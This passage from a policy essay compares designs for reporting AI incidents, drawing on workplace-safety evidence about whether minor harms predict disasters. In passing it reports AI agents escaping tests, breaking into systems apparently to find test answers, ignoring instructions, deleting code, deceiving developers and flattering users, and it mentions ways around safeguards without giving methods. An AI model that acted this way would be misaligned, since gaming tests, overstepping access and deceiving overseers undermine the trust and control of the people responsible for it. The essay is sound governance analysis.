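**Access for vetted researchers.** The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. They must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. A similar scheme could let researchers examine individual hiring records, which are too personal to publish, and test whether the provider's explanation for a gap in hiring outcomes is true. They could also compare several confidential reports of model escapes to look for a common cause. The main difficulty is choosing the researchers, because many people with the skills to analyse a frontier model have worked for a developer or hope to. Every additional reader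 also makes a leak more likely.

A discrimination case and a model vulnerability need different combinations of these methods. Suppose the vulnerability is a way to make a frontier model ignore its safeguards and give expert help with a weapon. A regulator might divide the information like this:

| | Biased hiring tool | Way around a frontier model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate warning | Employers that use the tool | Other developers, in confidence |
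| Early public entry | Provider, product, version, number of applicants and selection rates by group | Developer, date, kind of event and whether the developer has contained it |
| Vetted researchers | Individual records without names | The method, under secure conditions |
| Later publication | The provider's explanation and the authority's decision | The cause, and the method if it no longer works |
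| Permanently confidential | Applicants' identities | Anything that would still help someone build a weapon |

Even the short public entry about the vulnerability carries some risk, because attackers can learn from it that the vulnerability exists. The regulator could delay the entry for a few days while the developer limits access to the model. Publishing the hiring tool's selection rates carries no comparable risk, since knowing about a gap between 12% and 9% doesn't help anyone carry out an attack. The provider may lose customers, but those customers need the information to stop discriminating.

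## Whether frequent small harms give warning of rare disasters

One authority might still want to collect reports about both biased hiring tools and weaknesses in frontier models, even if the two need different handling. The best reason would be that minor and catastrophic events have the same causes. A regulator could then study thousands of everyday AI harms and fix the faults that would eventually lead to a disaster. If the causes differ, a fall in everyday harms could lead the regulator to believe wrongly that disasters had also become less likely.

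Workplace safety specialists have argued since 1931 about whether frequent small harms give warning of rare disasters. That year Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*, in which he estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. In the 1960s Frank Bird analysed 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for each serious injury. Safety trainers usually draw these numbers as a triangle or pyramid, which Rebbitt (2014) writes in *Pyramid Power* has reached "cult-like status".

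### Two claims in one triangle

The triangle combines two claims. One is that minor and major accidents occur in a fairly stable ratio. The other is that they have the same causes, so preventing minor accidents also prevents major ones.

Heinrich's ratio of 29 minor injuries to 1 major injury can hold even if the two kinds of injury have different causes. Suppose a group of factories records 29,000 minor injuries, all from trips and cuts, and 1,000 major injuries, all from faulty machinery. If the factories then prevent half of the trips and cuts, minor injuries fall to 14,500, but major injuries stay at 1,000.

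More generally, let s be the share of serious events that have the same causes as minor ones. If a company reduces those causes by a fraction r, serious events fall by

s × r

In the example, s is 0. Anyone who expects serious injuries to fall as fast as minor ones is assuming that s is 1. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) notes that most countries' accident statistics form some kind of pyramid. This is little evidence of the value of s, because mild outcomes outnumber grave ones for almost any kind of accident.

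Heinrich's evidence can't settle whether frequent small harms give warning of rare disasters. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, compared the four editions of Heinrich's book and found that the claim about causes kept changing. In the 1931 edition, Heinrich wrote that all 330 accidents "have the same cause". He dropped that sentence from the second edition and described the accidents as of the same kind, and in the third he added that they involved the same person. He never explained the changes, and his original data are missing. In the last edition, he mentions a study of more than 5,000 cases. By his ratio, over 4,500 of them would have been accidents without injury, which companies rarely recorded.

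Heinrich also counted any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation official as a "major injury". Many of these needed little more than first aid, so the triangle did not describe disasters. Manuele points out that applying its ratios to a fatal kind of accident gives absurd results, since a builder who steps backwards off the tenth floor would have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt.

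Later figures also show that no single ratio of minor to serious injuries fits all work. In British data from the mid-1990s, there were 207 major injuries and 2,754 minor ones for each death. In confined spaces, such as tanks, there were only about 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death.

### When minor accidents fall and serious ones do not

American insurance claims offer a better test of common causes. Between 1999 and 2003, claims worth less than $2,000 fell about five times as much, in percentage terms, as claims worth more than $50,000, according to figures Manuele takes from the National Council on Compensation Insurance. If the causes unique to serious injuries stayed the same, s would be about 0.2. This estimate is rough because a claim's cost is an imperfect measure of severity. Manuele also quotes DNV, a risk management company, which reported in 2004 that firms that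 manage small incidents well have fewer of them, but their rate of major accidents stays the same or rises slightly.

Airlines show a similar pattern. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared large US airlines' rates of non-fatal events from 1990 to early 1996 with their passengers' risk of death. The correlation was −0.10 for minor incidents and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents, so airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have a slightly lower risk of death. The correlation should have been positive if non-fatal events gave warning of fatal crashes. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at major US airlines doubled while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds.

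The negative correlations may be due to chance, because there were few large airlines and very few fatal crashes. Careful airlines may also report more incidents. Barnett and Wang still want safety staff to learn from every incident, but they object to using the number of incidents to measure how likely passengers are to die. An AI regulator could likewise learn a great deal from one report even if the total number of reports were no guide to the risk of a catastrophe.

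Studies that directly compare the causes of more and less severe accidents disagree. Salminen, Saari and colleagues, in *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* (1992), investigated 99 serious accidents, 20 of them fatal. The fatal accidents differed from the others in type and in contributing factors, which is some evidence that their causes differ. But because all 99 accidents were serious, the study did not compare deaths with trivial injuries. Yorio and Moore, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), cite later studies that also conflict. Saloniemi and Oksanen found that causes differed with severity, while Wright and van der Schaaf found that they were consistent on British railways.

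### Roof falls in American mines

The best statistical support for Heinrich comes from mining. Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether a mine's less serious incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. After they adjusted for hours worked and other types of incident, each additional permanently disabling injury raised the odds of a death the next year by 37%, and each additional event without injury raised them by 2%. Injuries of intermediate severity had no detectable effect.

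Only about three of every 1,000 yearly mine records included a death. Ten more events without injury would therefore raise a typical mine's yearly chance of a death from about 0.3% to less than 0.4%. A regulator could use that difference to decide which mines to inspect first, but not to predict which mine will have a death.

The study found no fixed ratio and did not test whether the causes were the same. The published models also did not separate underground coal mines from gravel pits. Some mines may be more dangerous in every way, in which case preventing minor injuries would not necessarily prevent deaths.

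Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, repeated the analysis for 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. Each near miss raised the odds of a fatal event in the following year by 3%, but disabling injuries, the strongest predictor in the earlier study, had no significant effect. The two studies used overlapping data, so their agreement on near misses is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. The second study also found that mines reported 67% more near misses in the year after a death. The mines may have become more dangerous, or their managers may have started reporting more carefully. AI developers that search their logs more thoroughly after the agent incidents of 2026 could likewise report more near misses.

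The mines' near misses came from a specific list of dangerous events that American mines must report even if nobody is hurt, including explosions, roof falls, hoist failures and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. About three-quarters of the events without injury in the first study were falls of rock from a roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone. The results therefore support reporting specific events that could have been deadly, like the short list suggested earlier for AI near misses, much more strongly than they support counting every small harm.

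### Texas City and the wrong safety figures

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to set up an independent inquiry. BP formed and paid for an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, distinguished personal safety (preventing injuries from accidents such as slips, trips and falls) from process safety (keeping dangerous materials from leaking, burning or exploding). BP had greatly improved its personal injury rates. It "mistakenly interpreted" this improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, according to the passage of the report that Izundu quotes in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. The panel found serious deficiencies at all five of BP's US refineries.

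A company can reduce falls with handrails and better boots, but these don't lower the pressure in a tank. BP's injury figures were therefore accurate measures of a different danger. This one case shows that a large company can improve its record on frequent harms while a catastrophic risk remains, but not how often this happens. The lesson also applied outside the oil industry, and the US Department of Energy (2007) circulated the findings to its own facilities.

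The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP's executives to improve incident reporting and adopt new indicators of safety. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, published a standard for such indicators, Recommended Practice 754. It has four tiers:

| Tier | What companies count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with the gravest consequences | A leak that starts a fire and kills a worker |
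| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak that causes a minor injury |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Pressure rises until a relief valve opens |
| 4 | Weaknesses in operations and management | Overdue inspections of safety equipment |

The first two tiers suit public reporting across the industry, while the other two mainly help managers at each site. The standard keeps the shape of Heinrich's pyramid but leaves out trips and falls unrelated to a release. An overdue inspection belongs at the bottom because it could lead to a failed valve, then a leak, and finally the explosion at the top. Whether more overdue inspections mean more explosions still has to be tested, but the indicators at least concern the same kind of accident.

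### Where AI harms might share a cause

There is a strong case that the failures of the hiring tool and the escaped model had unrelated causes. A hiring tool can learn bias from records of past hiring, and it may not use a language model. The breaches that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved badly configured tests, which better hiring records would not have secured.

The case against treating small harms as warnings of disasters is weaker when both involve general-purpose models. Wei and Heim list the accidental deletion of all of a company's code among the harms such systems have already caused. The company could report this as property damage, and the developer could treat it as an unwanted destructive action by the system. The same behaviour could do far more damage if the system had access to a hospital's computers.

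Manuele makes a similar exception to his criticism of Heinrich. He thinks frequent accidents may point to severe ones if a powerful source of energy was present, such as an electrical contact or a heavy vehicle. For AI, the equivalent would be the ability to run code, use passwords or control equipment. A small mistake by an agent with such access is probably better evidence of the risk of losing control than many rude chatbot replies.

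Some everyday harms might come from the same training flaw as dangerous behaviour by agents. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 flattered its users, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently looking for the answers to a test. In both cases, training may have rewarded the model for gaining approval or a high score rather than for the honest work the developer wanted. If so, complaints about flattery could be an early warning of more dangerous behaviour. But this explanation is broad enough to fit many failures, like the single cause in Heinrich's first edition, and the two models may have had different flaws.

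Poor management could also contribute to both small harms and disasters. Manuele cites James Reason, an expert on human error, who argued that decisions at the top of an organisation create hidden weaknesses throughout the organisation, such as poor design and gaps in supervision. A company that rushes its releases might test too little for bias and also neglect the security of its test environments. Texas City is a reason not to rely on this argument, because the same management did well on one kind of safety and badly on the other. The argument also applies only within a single company, and a firm that sells a hiring tool often has no connection to a frontier developer.

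Wei and Heim also apply normal accident theory to AI. The theory holds that severe accidents in complex systems are inevitable over time because small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Reports of small failures would then reveal some of the failures that could contribute to a future disaster, but the number of reports would not show which failures will combine, or when.

### Data that could decide the question

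An analyst would first need to know each incident's cause as well as its harm. Sidhu and colleagues group existing classification schemes by which of these they record. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme records the technical cause of a failure and marks it as known or only potential, while a scheme from CSET records the type of harm. Using both schemes on the same incidents would show which causes appear in both minor and grave ones. Suppose a model's tendency to ignore instructions caused 8% of minor incidents and 30% of grave ones. Eliminating that fault could then prevent up to 30% of grave incidents, and reports of minor ones would help developers find it.

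Incident categories have to be narrow enough to be informative. The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal scheme records who or what caused an event, whether it was intentional and when it happened, so two accidents with nothing else in common could get the same three labels.

Poor investigations are a bigger obstacle. Manuele read more than 1,700 workplace investigation reports and found the information on causes inadequate in about 80% of them. Investigators also tend to look harder after a serious accident, which can make its causes seem different from those of a minor one. People should therefore classify AI incidents without knowing how much harm followed. They would need the model's logs and, as Sidhu and colleagues recommend, records of the safeguards in place and of who approved later changes.

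Repeating the mining studies for AI would take far too long. Yorio and Moore had 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year. Observing five frontier developers every quarter for five years would provide only 100 observations, with few if any catastrophes among them.

Developers could get an answer sooner by experiment. Suppose a model that flatters users also oversteps its instructions in 100 of 10,000 agent tests. The developer retrains one copy to stop the flattery and gives another the same amount of unrelated training, to account for the effects of retraining itself. If the first copy then oversteps in 60 tests and the second in 100, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 comparisons. The result would suggest that flattery and overstepping have a common cause, at least in that model. It would not prove that the same cause could produce a catastrophe,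 and finding no difference would rule out only this one link. Developers would also have to publish the experiments that found no difference, or regulators would see only those that support a common cause.

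## One regime, two regimes, or a shared entry point

Nobody has yet shown that everyday AI harms and catastrophic ones have the same causes, but a government still has to decide whether to collect reports of both in one place. It has three main options:

- A single regime has one law, one trigger and one recipient.
- Separate regimes have different laws and recipients for everyday harms and for frontier models, as in California.
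- A shared entry point has one form and one place to send it. The answers on the form determine which authority gets the report, when it is due and who may read it.

The EU's AI Act resembles a single regime in that its definition of a serious incident covers both safety and rights harms, as Wei and Heim note. But it sets several reporting deadlines, and reports go to more than one recipient.

### Four cases under each design

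Suppose a country drafts a version of each design. Under its single regime, companies must report any of the AI Act's four harms to a national AI authority within 15 days. The authority publishes a standard entry with the company, product, date and type of harm.

The two-regime option consists of a consumer law and a frontier law. The consumer law has the same trigger and deadline as the single regime, but reports go to a consumer agency, which keeps a public register. The frontier law lists specific events, such as the theft of model weights. Developers have 48 hours to report them to a security office, which publishes only an anonymised yearly summary.

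Its shared entry point uses similar triggers but has different rules for each kind of case.

| Case | Design | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide linked to a chatbot | Single | A death | 15 days | AI authority | Standard entry |
| | Separate | A death | 15 days | Consumer agency | Register entry |
| | Shared entry | A death | 10 days | Consumer agency; the security office sees the model's name and version | Product, version and type of failure, with nothing about the victim |
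| Hiring disparity | Single | Large-scale violation of rights | 15 days | AI authority | Standard entry |
| | Separate | Large-scale violation of rights | 15 days | Consumer agency | Register entry |
| | Shared entry | A gap above a set size that chance can't explain | 15 days after the company finds the gap | Equality body | Product, version and selection rates by group |
| Agent escapes a test, no injuries | Single | None | None | Nobody | Nothing |
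| | Separate | Unauthorised entry into another system | 48 hours | Security office | A line in the yearly summary |
| | Shared entry | Unauthorised entry into another system | 24 hours for the system's owner, 48 for the authority | Owner and security office | Developer, date and type of event, after containment |
| Stolen weights, no known misuse | Single | None | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| | Separate | Theft of weights | 48 hours | Security office | A line in the yearly summary |
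| | Shared entry | Theft of weights | 24 hours for a first notice | Security office, which warns other developers | Developer and date, after a short delay |

The single regime misses the escape and the theft because neither has yet caused one of the four harms. The country could widen the trigger to cover events that could plausibly lead to harm, as the OECD's definition of a hazard does. But the wider trigger would apply to every product under the law. An employer whose staff caught a faulty update to a hiring tool before anyone used it might have to report the fault too.

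A single deadline is also a problem. If a developer discovers on 1 March that attackers have copied its weights, a 15-day limit lets it wait until 16 March to report it. A 48-hour limit would suit the theft, but it would give an employer that found a gap in its hiring figures barely enough time to check whether chance could explain it. A single publication rule fails too, because rejected applicants need to see the selection rates, but the agent's escape route has to stay secret.

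The country could solve these problems by writing several triggers, deadlines and publication rules into its single law. It would then have separate regimes inside one statute, roughly as the EU does.

The separate regimes cover all four cases, but only because this imaginary country drafted both laws with those cases in mind. California's current laws require an individual report of the escape only if the agent deceived its developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. They require no individual report in the other three cases.

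The shared entry point also helps when more than one case involves the same model. Suppose the consumer agency learns in March that a chatbot's safeguards fail in very long conversations. In June the security office learns that an agent running on the same model began ignoring its instructions after several hours of work. Under separate regimes neither office would see the other's report, but with a shared entry point both could see that the reports concern the same version of the model. They would still have to investigate whether the failures are related.

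### Arguments for keeping reports together

The same model can cause both everyday harms and catastrophic near misses. Schwab and colleagues point out that training sets a model's capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. Wei and Heim add that one incident can involve several types of harm, such as when a discriminatory output leads to a physical injury. An authority responsible for only one type might misunderstand what happened.

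The best reply is that two authorities can share a model's name and version even if they operate under different laws. This works only if the reporting form requires companies to provide that information, and the OECD's form makes it optional.

The second argument is about duplication. In the United States, 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 requirements, some of them overlapping, to report cybersecurity incidents. Wei and Heim cite this example to warn that scattered reports are hard to combine and that extra paperwork discourages people from reporting.

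Frontier AI is heading the same way. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares state and international rules up to June 2026. Illinois uses the same reporting deadlines as California, while New York and the EU's Code of Practice set their own. A Massachusetts bill would adopt California's deadlines, and a Michigan bill would let the developer decide whether and how to report. Even if neither bill passes, a developer could soon owe four reports for one grave incident, to California, Illinois, New York and the EU.

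Duplicate reports can still be useful. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that the aviation regulator's reporting systems captured 91% of them. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added information to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere. Several channels gave a fuller picture than one would have, but somebody had to match up the reports. Duplication is therefore an argument for one form and one database rather than for one regime.

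The strongest argument for combining reports is that some patterns are visible only across companies. In the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, every reporting duty requires a single party to report on what it controls, and no instrument creates a body to examine the reports together. As a result, nobody is responsible for noticing when the same failure appears in several models or when several products harm the same group of people.

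Suppose five vendors sell hiring tools that all run on the same model. Each tool screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and selects 12% of one and 10% of the other. A fair tool would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time, so no vendor has much reason for concern. If the results are combined, there are 5,000 applicants per group, and chance would produce such a gap about once in 700 times. An authority with all five sets of figures could detect a problem that no vendor could detect from its own figures.

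Schwab and colleagues identify this gap but do not argue that one authority should have all the powers. A statistics office could pool the figures and pass its findings to an equality body, which would investigate. Incident reports alone would not be enough, because the office would need comparable figures from every vendor, including those that had found nothing wrong.

### Arguments for keeping them apart

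The most common objection to a combined system is that rare, grave reports would get lost among ordinary ones. Wei and Heim warn that product complaints can crowd out reports of safety and rights problems.

Sorting at the entry point reduces this danger, but people will sometimes choose the wrong category. Suppose the public files 100,000 reports a year and developers file 20 about escapes or thefts. If the public wrongly reports that an AI system is out of control in 2% of its filings, the security office receives 2,000 mistaken reports, or 100 for every real one from a developer. A small team could still read them, since they would average about eight per working day.

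The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because if a developer ticks the wrong box, its report of a theft could sit for weeks among 100,000 consumer complaints. The entry point should therefore send every report from a registered frontier developer to the security office first, whatever box the developer ticked.

Differences in expertise and secrecy are another argument for separate regimes. A specialist in employment discrimination can't judge whether a developer has contained a theft of model weights, and a security engineer may not know when the law allows an employer to treat groups differently. According to Wei and Heim, governments have generally given security incidents to different regulators or put them in separate systems. Reports of security weaknesses also need more secrecy.

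A shared entry point would also attract attackers, since it might hold descriptions of how several models had escaped. To limit the damage from a breach, it could collect only a short first notice naming the developer, the model, the type of event and a contact. The security office would then get the details through its own secure channel. Other authorities would know less as a result, so the security office would have to tell the consumer agency when a weakness also affected ordinary users.

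The third argument is that enforcement and learning conflict, which is why Wei and Heim think a government might need one voluntary system for learning and another that lets citizens prompt audits. This is a good reason to separate reports, but it doesn't support separating everyday harms from catastrophic ones. After a chatbot suicide, the family may want the company punished, while other developers need to learn which safeguard failed. The theft of a frontier model creates both needs too. A government persuaded by this argument would create one channel for enforcement and one for learning, and each would accept both kinds of event.

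### How older industries divide their reports

Wei and Heim studied nine American industries, which show which divisions between reporting systems have lasted. Their comparison table has 28 entries from seven of the industries and leaves out workplace safety and healthcare, because individual employers and hospitals do much of the reporting in those two. Civilian aviation has seven entries, including a public hotline that can lead to enforcement, a channel for companies to disclose their own violations, and NASA's confidential system. The aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. The International Atomic Energy Agency has three systems, for nuclear power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

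A single regime for all AI would therefore be unusual, since even one industry often has several reporting systems. But these industries mostly divide reports by who files them and what the recipient will do with them, and they often accept near misses and actual harm through the same system. This is some evidence against sending reports of an AI agent's escape to different authorities depending on whether it caused harm.

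Few of these systems accept rights cases as well as safety ones, so the hiring disparity is the exception among the four cases. Wei and Heim leave open whether AI should have a separate system for each type of incident or one system that sends each report to the right place. The evidence shows what American governments built over several decades, but not whether fewer systems would have worked better.

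### Entry points in practice

The United States already has a shared entry point for some physical accidents. The Coast Guard's National Response Center takes many kinds of reports and forwards them to other agencies. Reports of environmental damage go to the Environmental Protection Agency, and reports of railway accidents go to the railway regulator. Wei and Heim cite the center as an example of a single point of contact that simplifies reporting.

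AI incidents would be harder to sort. Someone who sees a derailed train knows it is a railway accident, but a parent who reports a chatbot probably doesn't know whose model it uses or which law applies. Staff at the entry point would need authority to send one report to several agencies. The law should treat a report as filed when the entry point receives it, so that a company doesn't miss a deadline because an official forwarded its report to the wrong office. Australia's experience with the Medicare portal, where OpenAI's warning reached an inbox for security tips from the public, shows why a known address would help.

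In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reporting cyber and data incidents, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Companies would use it to file reports under several laws, including NIS2, DORA and the GDPR, and it would pass the information to the relevant authorities. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments adopted in July 2026, which instead require some reports about high-risk systems to go to the AI Office.

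The Commission's proposal did not include serious incidents under the AI Act. Adding them would help companies in sectors with several reporting duties. A bank could use the same form to report a credit model's crash under DORA and to report discrimination by the model to the authority that handles rights. Each law would still define which incidents must be reported, so the shared entry point would simplify filing without making more events reportable.

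Many people would not use a government entry point. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A regulator that wants to hear about chatbot injuries therefore needs companies to forward the serious complaints they receive. One form could still serve everyone if it had different questions for different groups, as the American drug regulator's MedWatch has for patients and professionals.

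### Reports without a duty behind them

A shared entry point is of little use if no law requires companies to report incidents. Schwab and colleagues looked for duties to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. They found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no such duty of their own. Two of these, France and Germany, rely on EU law, and the other eight, including Canada, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, have no duty at all.

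Existing provisions are often incomplete. Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Nineteen of the 27 provisions specify no consequence. Outside the EU, no AI provider is currently under a binding duty to report serious incidents.

Some countries use channels built for other purposes to report AI incidents. Of the 27 provisions the paper counts, eight use an older channel and at least ten create one for AI. That is more mixed than the paper's summary, which describes reporting duties as travelling "down channels borrowed from other regimes". Seven of the eight provisions that borrow a channel are in guidance, not binding law. The borrowed channels come from rules on financial crime, cyber incidents, data and health breaches, and online safety.

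Borrowing an existing reporting channel is quick, because the regulator already knows the companies and has powers over them. But the channel usually keeps its old criteria for what must be reported. A theft of weights would probably count as a cyber incident, and the organisation whose systems an escaped agent entered could report a break-in. The suicide and the hiring disparity might not trigger a report, since neither involves a data breach, an outage or a suspicious payment.

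A government can adapt the conditions that trigger a report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial bodies to file a report when their suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes, which lets officials pick out the AI cases later. Guidance for South Korea's financial sector goes further and asks companies to report immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the financial system may occur. This covers some near misses, but the guidance is voluntary and applies to only one sector. No jurisdiction in the sample has a binding duty to report near misses.

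The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found a similar weakness in a different sample, in which more countries seemed able to detect AI risks than to warn other countries about them. Of the 24 countries it assessed, 16 had fairly stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring AI risks. Only seven had them for notifying other countries, sharing cases and running joint exercises, and six had them for incident reports and near misses. The ratings are based on public documents, so they may miss private arrangements or overrate plans that work badly.

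The World Internet Conference wants countries to connect incident reporting with emergency response, using the OECD's common form as a starting point, and to test the procedures in small pilots first. It doesn't choose among the three designs, but it recommends different responses to frequent harms and irreversible ones, so a shared entry point fits its advice better than a single set of rules. Dixon and Frase's hybrid proposal, in which agencies adapt a central authority's minimum requirements, also fits a shared entry point better.

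### Federal plans in the United States

American federal proposals have mostly favoured voluntary reporting. In 2024, members of Congress introduced bills to create or explore voluntary systems within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and has no general power to punish companies. A federal advisory committee also recommended reporting of adverse events. White House memoranda that year required government contractors to report serious AI incidents to federal agencies, but this requirement covers only what the government buys.

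One of the bills, the Secure A.I. Act, defined two kinds of incident. A safety incident was an event that increased the risk that an AI system would cause physical or psychological harm, or endanger life, health, property or the environment. A security incident was an event that made it easier for outsiders to extract information about a system or manipulate it. Neither definition requires harm to have occurred. The suicide would clearly be a safety incident, and the escape probably would be too. The theft might count as a security incident. The hiring disparity fits neither definition well.

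The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended building federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, though Wei and Heim read this as mostly about security. CSIS reports that in 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI also began an initiative on standards for AI agents. Such standards could help with incident reporting if they specified which records an agent must keep, but neither testing before release nor voluntary standards require a developer to report what goes wrong later.

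Companies might be more willing to report incidents to NIST because, like NASA, it lacks enforcement powers, but for the same reason it could not demand logs from a developer that did not report. A federal entry point at NIST would therefore work best if another agency could compel reports and investigate them.

The administration wants a light national law that would override state AI laws, according to CSIS. CSIS suggests using the states' experience as a blueprint. One national deadline would spare developers some duplicate filings. But if Congress copied California's triggers, as New York did, the national law would have the same gaps in the four cases. Depending on its wording, it could also override state laws on everyday harms, such as California's companion chatbot law, and leave the country with only the frontier half of a two-regime system.
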